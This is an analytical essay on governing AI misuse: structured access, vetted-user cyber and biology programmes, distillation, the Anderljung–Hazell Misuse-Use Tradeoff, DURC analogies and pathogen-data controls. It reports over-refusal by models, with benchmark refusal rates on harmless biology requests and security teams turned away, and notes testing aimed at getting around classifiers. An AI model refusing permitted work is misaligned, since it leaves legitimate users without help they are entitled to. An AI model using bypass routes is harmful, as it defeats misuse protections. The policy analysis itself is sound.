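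Shevlane replies that someone other than the developer could make the decisions. Governments could set standards for which capabilities developers offer and to whom, just as they already forbid shops from selling alcohol to children. They could also require developers to let outsiders study their models. An independent body could set the standards instead, or run a central platform that hosts models from many developers and employs experts to decide on access. Such a platform would also help university groups that cannot afford to run their own interface.

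He also doubts that giving everyone a technology gives everyone power. A person who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it, but no say over how anyone else uses it. Some tools mostly help people who are already powerful. If handcuffs became widely available, he writes, the power to arrest people would still belong to the police. Similarly, an employee cannot use the company's AI surveillance system to monitor the boss.

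The reply about surveillance is convincing, but it does not apply to every kind of AI. A model that finds software flaws helps protect a small charity that runs its own website, but the charity loses that protection if the developer serves only large firms. The reply about regulation shows that structured access does not have to concentrate power in companies. Whether it does in practice depends on institutions that did not exist when he wrote.

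### What outside researchers need

Structured access can also keep out the people best placed to check a developer's claims. Shevlane hoped that interfaces would improve enough to avoid this. For example, a researcher might send the developer a program for analysing the model, and the developer could run it and return the results without revealing the weights.

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, a white paper from GovAI and Oxford's Martin School, asked what access such work requires. They distinguish five kinds:

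- sampling, which means sending prompts and reading the replies, sometimes with the probabilities the model gave to each possible next word
- fine-tuning, or training the model further
- inspecting its internal workings
- changing those workings to see what happens
- background information, such as the training data or related models of different sizes.

They then examined 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers. None of the 44 papers on aligning models with what users want or on explaining how models work internally relied solely on an interface. The researchers either used a model their own organisation had built or downloaded one. Interfaces were more useful for testing how models behave, but only 5 of the 15 papers on this relied solely on them.

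Seven of the interviewees, all at universities, said that access influenced which projects they took on. Eight complained that they knew too little about the models. In one published case, a researcher attributed a model's behaviour to a particular training method and later learned that the developer had not used it. Downloadable models were not always a substitute, because some behaviour that researchers wanted to study appeared only in the largest models.

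Bucknall and Trager recommend a research interface for trusted people working on relevant projects. It would offer fine-tuning, word probabilities, families of related models and more information about training, and would keep old versions available so that others could repeat experiments. They think full access to a model's internals might become essential if methods for reading them mature, but they do not ask for it as a basic feature.

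How much access outside evaluators should have to models is still unsettled. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give them "appropriate" access, but describes this only in broad terms. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends common terms and access tiers, and urges developers not to let security concerns prevent evaluations that matter for safety.

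### Vetted users in 2026

The leading laboratories now use structured access for their strongest cybersecurity and biology capabilities. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) described a pilot scheme for cybersecurity work that began in February 2026. By April the company planned to admit thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of verified security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models do to checking who uses them. In September, Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (2026) reported that the company would restrict those features of its new model because of concerns about hacking.

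Anthropic released one model in two forms in June 2026. The public could use Claude Fable 5, while a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers look for risky requests and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions but would, for the time being, affect most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones.

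This burdens legitimate users, and Anderljung and Hazell weigh such burdens in their Misuse-Use Tradeoff. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many security teams had faced a similar problem because leading models kept refusing to help them. Giving vetted users access can reduce this burden without removing the safeguards for everyone.

More than 1,000 hours of outside testing in a bounty programme found no general way around the safeguards, but Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such methods, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people using them before they do much harm. It therefore keeps users' traffic on these models for 30 days by default, which somewhat reduces users' privacy.

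The current version, Mythos 5.2, is open to vetted security teams and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October, describes three tiers of access. Applicants must identify themselves, describe their security work and confirm that they meet the security requirements for their tier. Anthropic lets individuals apply only for the defensive tier, so an independent researcher has fewer options than a company.

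The developer, then, mostly decides who gets access. It builds and sells the model, writes the rules and vets the customers. DURC review under the old policy also began with the institution doing the work, but the agency funding it had to approve the plan. No neutral body of the kind Shevlane suggested has that role in these programmes.

Governments can intervene, though. On 12 June, days after the launch, the American government abruptly ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic suspended the models, and the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, according to the German broadcaster DW, which also reported that OpenAI had been asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The episode shows that developers don't always have the final say over access, but it is much less clear that it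 answers the worry about concentrated power. Shevlane had imagined public standards for who should get which capabilities, whereas the order was based on nationality, which is a poor guide to whether someone will misuse a model.

### Open weights and distillation

All of these controls work only if users cannot get an equally capable model elsewhere. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards, and nobody can withdraw the copies. One laboratory's careful vetting does little to stop a user who can get the same abilities from another laboratory's open model. A restriction may therefore only delay access to those abilities, and a developer cannot know in advance for how long.

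Several of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees in 2023 found the best downloadable models too weak for some of their research. The further closed models are ahead of open ones, the more a closed interface can protect against misuse, but outside researchers also become more dependent on the companies they are trying to check.

A rival can narrow the gap without stealing the weights by using distillation, which means sending a model large numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Shevlane anticipated this, calling it model stealing, and suggested limits on queries. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities this way, and requests to Fable 5 that look like distillation go to the weaker model instead. Distillation is dangerous because the copy may lack the original's safeguards and its maker can publish the weights.

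A developer probably cannot prevent distillation altogether, since any useful answer can also serve as training data. Stricter limits would also hamper honest researchers, who may need thousands of replies for a reliable experiment. Bucknall and Trager want researchers to see the model's word probabilities, but these would also help someone trying to copy the model.

How much a delay helps depends on what defenders can do in that time. The firms in Project Glasswing could use the delay to repair software, but the same few months may provide much less protection in biology, where defences take longer to develop.

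## When limits on AI capabilities are justified

Identity checks, filters and query limits hinder some people with good reasons to use a model. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) ask when a restriction prevents enough harm to justify this. They define misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, which excludes accidents. They use "capabilities" to mean anything a person needs to carry out a misuse, including things unrelated to AI, such as chemical ingredients or convincing social media accounts.

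### The Misuse Chain

Anderljung and Hazell divide a misuse into stages, which they call the Misuse Chain, and sort measures against it by stage. At the start, someone acquires the capabilities and misuses them. Developers can intervene here with use controls like those Shevlane describes. For example, OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the training data of its image generator, DALL-E 2. Cloud companies can also check who is renting their computers.

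The misuse then does harm, for example when a false story spreads on social media, and the platform can limit this by labelling the story or slowing its spread. Finally, society responds by punishing the culprit or changing its rules. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2 to submit 1,001 comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. Officials took the comments seriously until the student told them where they had come from. Partly because of this, the federal government's comment website added tests to keep out bots.

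Later measures are usually better targeted because the people applying them know more. Someone who asks a language model for the best ways to hack a particular network may be a criminal or a security professional, and the developer often cannot tell which. Police investigating a break-in have much less doubt. This is partly why societies mostly deal with deliberate harm by finding and punishing the people who cause it. There are plenty of exceptions, though. Commercial drones have virtual boundaries they do not cross, and governments restrict many ingredients of chemical weapons.

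An early measure can be useful even if it doesn't stop misuse. A developer can watermark its model's text with a statistical pattern, invisible to readers, that lets a platform detect and label the text later. The developer can also keep records that police could obtain with a warrant. Another model can remove the watermark by paraphrasing the text, and records raise privacy concerns, but legitimate users would hardly notice either measure.

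### Three conditions for restricting capabilities

Anderljung and Hazell prefer later measures where those work, and give three conditions that make it more reasonable to restrict capabilities:

1. Measures at other stages fall short. It is very hard to defend against a nuclear weapon, and retaliation risks escalation, so governments try to stop the weapons from spreading.
2. The harm is large. DeepNude, an app that removed people's clothes in photographs, had so little legitimate value that even a blunt restriction would have cost almost nothing. Where a system is useful overall but could do severe harm, it may be worth spending a lot to design a precise restriction.
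3. A targeted measure exists. A filter that judges one request at a time makes many mistakes, but a developer using structured access can look for users who repeatedly ask for suspicious things.

It is not entirely clear how many of these three conditions must hold. The paper's abstract joins them with "and", but in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, their summary for GovAI, Anderljung and Hazell say that restrictions are most warranted when "some or all" hold. The looser version fits their examples better, since DeepNude's harm alone seems enough to justify restricting it.

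They add that detection often works best when few people know how it operates, just as speed cameras in undisclosed locations catch more drivers. They do not discuss the main drawback, which is that a biologist who loses access under a secret rule has little chance of contesting it.

### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Anderljung and Hazell also offer a formula for comparing the harm a measure prevents with the legitimate benefit it destroys:

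Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses flagged ÷ share of uses flagged) × (average effect on a flagged misuse ÷ average effect on a flagged use)

"Uses" here means legitimate uses. Harm and value include effects on third parties, such as the public benefit of letting academics study a leading model. A result above 1 means the harm the measure prevents is greater than the benefit it destroys.

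In the prose, Anderljung and Hazell mistakenly invert their equation for the Targetedness Ratio, defining it as the percentage fall in the value of use divided by the percentage fall in harm from misuse. By that definition, a precise measure would score low. They clearly meant the equation, because elsewhere they treat a high ratio as good.

In an invented example, a model has 100,000 legitimate uses a year worth $10 each, or $1 million in total, and 100 misuses that cost $50,000 each, or $5 million. The Value Ratio is therefore 5. The developer adds a filter that flags 80% of the misuses and 4% of the legitimate uses, so the first factor of the Targetedness Ratio is 20. Flagging halves the harm of a misuse but removes all the value of a legitimate use, so the second factor is 0.5. Multiplying the two factors gives a Targetedness Ratio of 10, and multiplying that by the Value Ratio gives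 a Misuse-Use Tradeoff of 50. The filter prevents $2 million of harm, which is 50 times the $40,000 of legitimate value it destroys.

About 98% of the requests this filter flags are legitimate (4,000 of 4,080). Such a filter can still be worth having if misuse does enough damage.

The result depends heavily on what attackers do after they are flagged. If they can switch to another model, flagging might reduce the harm of a misuse by only 1%. The Targetedness Ratio would then be 0.2 and the final result 1, the break-even point, even though the filter is as accurate as before. Shevlane and Dafoe's counterfactual possession plays a similar role in decisions about publication.

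However, attackers differ in how hard they will try. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a theoretical paper on open-weight models, shows that safeguards can be worth including even when skilled users can remove them, because they still deter opportunists. But safeguards also slow down people doing defensive work, so in the paper's model, whether they are worth including depends on how much casual misuse they deter and how much friction they add.

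The formula leaves out fixed costs, such as building the filter and paying staff to handle appeals. The filter in the example would easily be worth $500,000 in such costs. On a service a thousandth of the size, it would prevent $2,000 of harm and destroy $40 of value. The formula would still give 50, but the filter would not be worth $500,000.

The formula also has no term for how well other measures work, although that is one of the three conditions. A sensible way to include it is to count only the harm that would remain after those measures. If platforms and police already prevented nine-tenths of the harm in the example, the Value Ratio would fall to 0.5 and the result to 5.

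### Toxins, images and phishing

The strongest of the paper's three cases concerns MegaSyn, an AI system that designs drug molecules. It normally rewards molecules for useful biological activity and penalises them for toxicity. In 2021 two researchers reversed the settings to see what would happen. After a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, the system had listed over 40,000 toxic molecules and predicted that some would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. The list included VX itself, according to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, a report on the conference where a team member presented the work.

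Anderljung and Hazell think the risk of chemical weapons justifies restricting the capabilities of drug-discovery models. An attacker could release a chemical weapon almost anywhere, which makes defence difficult, and punishment comes too late unless police catch the attacker at the planning stage. They propose that developers offer these models only through an interface that blocks molecules above some level of toxicity. Researchers working on antidotes could apply for an exemption. The developer would also keep a record of what the model produced and for whom, which could help police stop an attack or trace the people responsible.

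The weakness is that the researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software, so a competent attacker could build something similar. Anderljung and Hazell accept this but reply that it is still worth reducing the number of people who can do harm. They also think controls outside AI probably matter more. Someone still has to make the molecule a computer designs, so chemical synthesis companies could screen their orders and report dangerous ones, and governments could tighten control of the equipment and ingredients. *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025), the later journal version, makes the same point about biological weapons, with DNA synthesis screening as the example.

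The case for early restrictions is weaker for fake images. Filters may let through a disguised request for gore, for example one that asks for a fallen horse surrounded by red liquid instead of blood, but reject an innocent request that mentions breaststroke. Anderljung and Hazell put more weight on watermarks, which would help platforms label or remove harmful pictures. They are even more doubtful about stopping models from writing spear phishing emails (fraudulent messages tailored to one recipient). These look much like marketing emails, and a determined criminal could retrain a model to write them. The best defence may be software that screens incoming mail, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

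### The small role of publication review

Anderljung and Hazell spend one paragraph of the paper on reviewing research before publication, which caused so much trouble over H5N1. They treat knowledge of AI methods as an input to a model, like computing power, data and talent. They expect limits on access to this knowledge to be "blunt" but sometimes warranted. Researchers could withhold certain findings, conferences and journals could review the ethics of papers, and in extreme cases governments could consider secrecy orders, which stop inventors from disclosing the contents of a patent application.

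Anderljung and Hazell do not discuss DURC, but their argument suggests why they would not make a similar system central to AI policy. A general finding about how to train models is many steps removed from any particular misuse, and a reviewer does not know who will read it. Biology reviewers have the same problem, but the argument for acting early is stronger in biology because a dangerous pathogen may be very hard to contain once released.

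### Should a list or a ratio decide?

Alexei Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis, of the French research centre CEA-Saclay, wanted to apply DURC to AI much more directly. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, translate its seven categories as follows:

| Effect of a biology experiment | Counterpart in language models |
|---|---|
| Makes an agent more harmful | Persuasive disinformation, deepfakes, stronger cyberattacks |
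| Defeats immunity or a vaccine | Progress that outpaces fact-checking, watermarks and content moderation |
| Confers resistance to treatment or helps an agent escape detection | Unpredictable or undetectable behaviour without reliable controls |
| Makes an agent more stable or transmissible | Disguised malicious code, and toxic text produced too fast for people to control |
| Changes which hosts or tissues an agent infects | Low costs that let many more people misuse models |
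| Makes a host population more susceptible | Dependence on AI and loss of trust in sources of information |
| Creates a new agent or recreates an extinct one | New kinds of harm, and new ways of doing familiar harm |

Some of these translations are strained. The range of animals a virus can infect is a property of the virus, whereas the price of running a model depends mostly on the market. A bigger problem is that almost any capable language model would match most of the table, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that research on generative AI, including language models, can count as DURC. The categories helped officials in biology pick out a small part of a large field, but in AI they cover most of the field, so a reviewer would still need another way to decide which projects deserve attention.

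Grinbaum and Adomaitis don't want to prohibit this research, and they acknowledge the limits of DURC. Biologists struggled to apply guidelines that asked them to consider scenarios "highly unlikely but still credible". The benefits of language models are hard to quantify, and governments cannot use research funding to control companies that hardly need it. They still see symbolic and political value in the label, because applying it would recognize how much the technology affects society. Their practical recommendations include testing models for abuse, publishing the results and watermarking output. These are sensible, but a regulator could adopt all of them without the seven categories.

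People can use a list of dangerous effects before they have much evidence. A researcher can check a proposed experiment against seven effects without knowing how many terrorists might read the paper. A list is also public, so two laboratories have some chance of reaching the same answer. It works best when the dangerous effects are few and specific, which is seldom true of a general-purpose model.

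To use Anderljung and Hazell's Value Ratio, a decision-maker has to count what legitimate users would lose from a restriction, and may find that the restriction isn't justified even though the model is dangerous. But the ratio depends on estimates of how likely misuse is. Suppose a model provides $1 million of legitimate value a year and the only misuse that matters is a pandemic costing $1 trillion. If the yearly chance of the model causing one is one in a million, the ratio is 1. If the chance is one in 10,000, the ratio is 100. Nobody can estimate such a small probability well enough to choose between those figures, and a company that wants to release its model has a reason to prefer the lower one.

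A developer can use a list to decide whether to examine a model, and the ratio to choose between a filter, identity checks and doing nothing. The old DURC process combined the two approaches to some extent, since institutions weighed risks against benefits once a project matched the list.

### Attempts to measure the tradeoff

In 2023 Anderljung and Hazell called for empirical estimates of the tradeoff. Researchers have since measured parts of it for biology. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested many models on the same biology prompts and found refusal rates ranging from 0.6% for Llama 3.3 70B and two other models to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research requests. GPT-5.5's refusals were poorly targeted, since it refused 57.9% of these harmless requests but only 51.9% of the borderline ones.

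Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, tested whether safeguards could distinguish suspicious questions from similar harmless ones. On 104 pairs of questions, two setups built on Claude Opus intervened more often on the suspicious question, by refusing, adding a warning or removing part of the answer. But the upper estimates for the share of harmless questions affected were 52% and 41%, above the 20% limit Mahato had set. In an earlier test, the provider's own refusals accounted for nearly all the ability to distinguish the two kinds of question, and the extra filters added nothing.

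This kind of work can supply the first half of the Targetedness Ratio, the shares of misuses and uses that a safeguard flags. It cannot measure how much harm a refusal prevents, and Mahato explicitly makes no claim of reduced biological risk. The Value Ratio still depends largely on judgement.

AI companies have to judge when limits on capabilities are justified. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company accepted many false alarms on biology when it launched the model because it thought that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a better filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. In August it retrained the filter, which cut blocked biology requests by about 85% in its tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, Opus 5, so professional biologists gained much less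 than people asking about their lab results.

The update almost certainly improved the tradeoff if the new filter catches about as much misuse as the old one. Anthropic says the new filter still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research requests, but gives no figure. When Opus 5, a weaker model, answers instead of Fable 5, a legitimate user loses only the difference in capability between the two models, and so does an attacker.

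### A proposal to control pathogen data

In February 2026 a group of biosecurity researchers and lawyers proposed restricting some of the data that biological AI models learn from. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological data into five levels, the lowest of which covers the vast majority and carries no restrictions. The highest level covers data that link changes in potential pandemic viruses to greater transmissibility, virulence or ability to evade immunity. Researchers would use the most sensitive data inside secure computer systems, where they could run their programs but take out only results that had passed a check.

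Bloomfield and colleagues draw four lessons from earlier research oversight, including DURC:

- Rules should be clear. DURC policies asked scientists whether a dangerous result was "reasonably anticipated", which left too much to local opinion.
- A neutral body should enforce them. American oversight has relied heavily on research funders and on committees at the institutions doing the work.
- Researchers should get decisions by a fixed deadline and be able to appeal.
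- The rules should bind everyone, including private companies that take no government money.

They want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. This would fix some faults in DURC, but the proposal keeps more of the old system than it first appears to. The lead researcher would still classify the data first, and an institutional or regional committee would usually review that decision. The definitions of the four restricted levels also begin with data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model something dangerous, the same phrase that Bloomfield and colleagues criticise. The board is meant to replace this phrase with specific lists of virus families, types of data and quantities, and the proposal will be clearer than DURC only if it does.

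The proposal most easily meets the condition about large harm, one of Anderljung and Hazell's three, because the danger is a pandemic. There is also a good case that other measures fall short, because open-weight models leave gaps in filtering and desktop DNA printers leave gaps in screening.

It is harder to say whether the measure is well targeted. It would affect few legitimate researchers, because most data would stay open and the board would lift restrictions on data about pathogens causing a serious outbreak. But it is unclear how much it would hinder attackers, since it covers only new data and everything already public would remain available. There is some evidence that withholding data limits what a model can do. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model then did poorly on tasks involving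 human viruses. But some of Bloomfield and colleagues later trained it further on human viruses, which made it better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Anyone who already has suitable data could try the same thing.

Campbell, Herington and White (2026) give another reason for caution in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*. They found that leaving sensitive data out of a training set did not stop models from extrapolating to the missing region, and that deliberately adding errors to the sensitive data worked better. They tested this on artificial data and on how readily molecules dissolve in fat, a much simpler problem than designing a virus, so the result may not carry over. Adding errors could also make toxicity predictions less reliable for researchers trying to avoid harmful drugs.

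Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict how well viruses will thrive from genetic sequences alone, without the experimental data that their upper levels are meant to protect. They say they will have to revise the levels if that approach keeps improving. The secure systems would also need enough computing power to train AI models, a large fixed cost that they want Congress to help pay. It would make sense to test how much each type of data adds to a model's dangerous abilities before building these systems.
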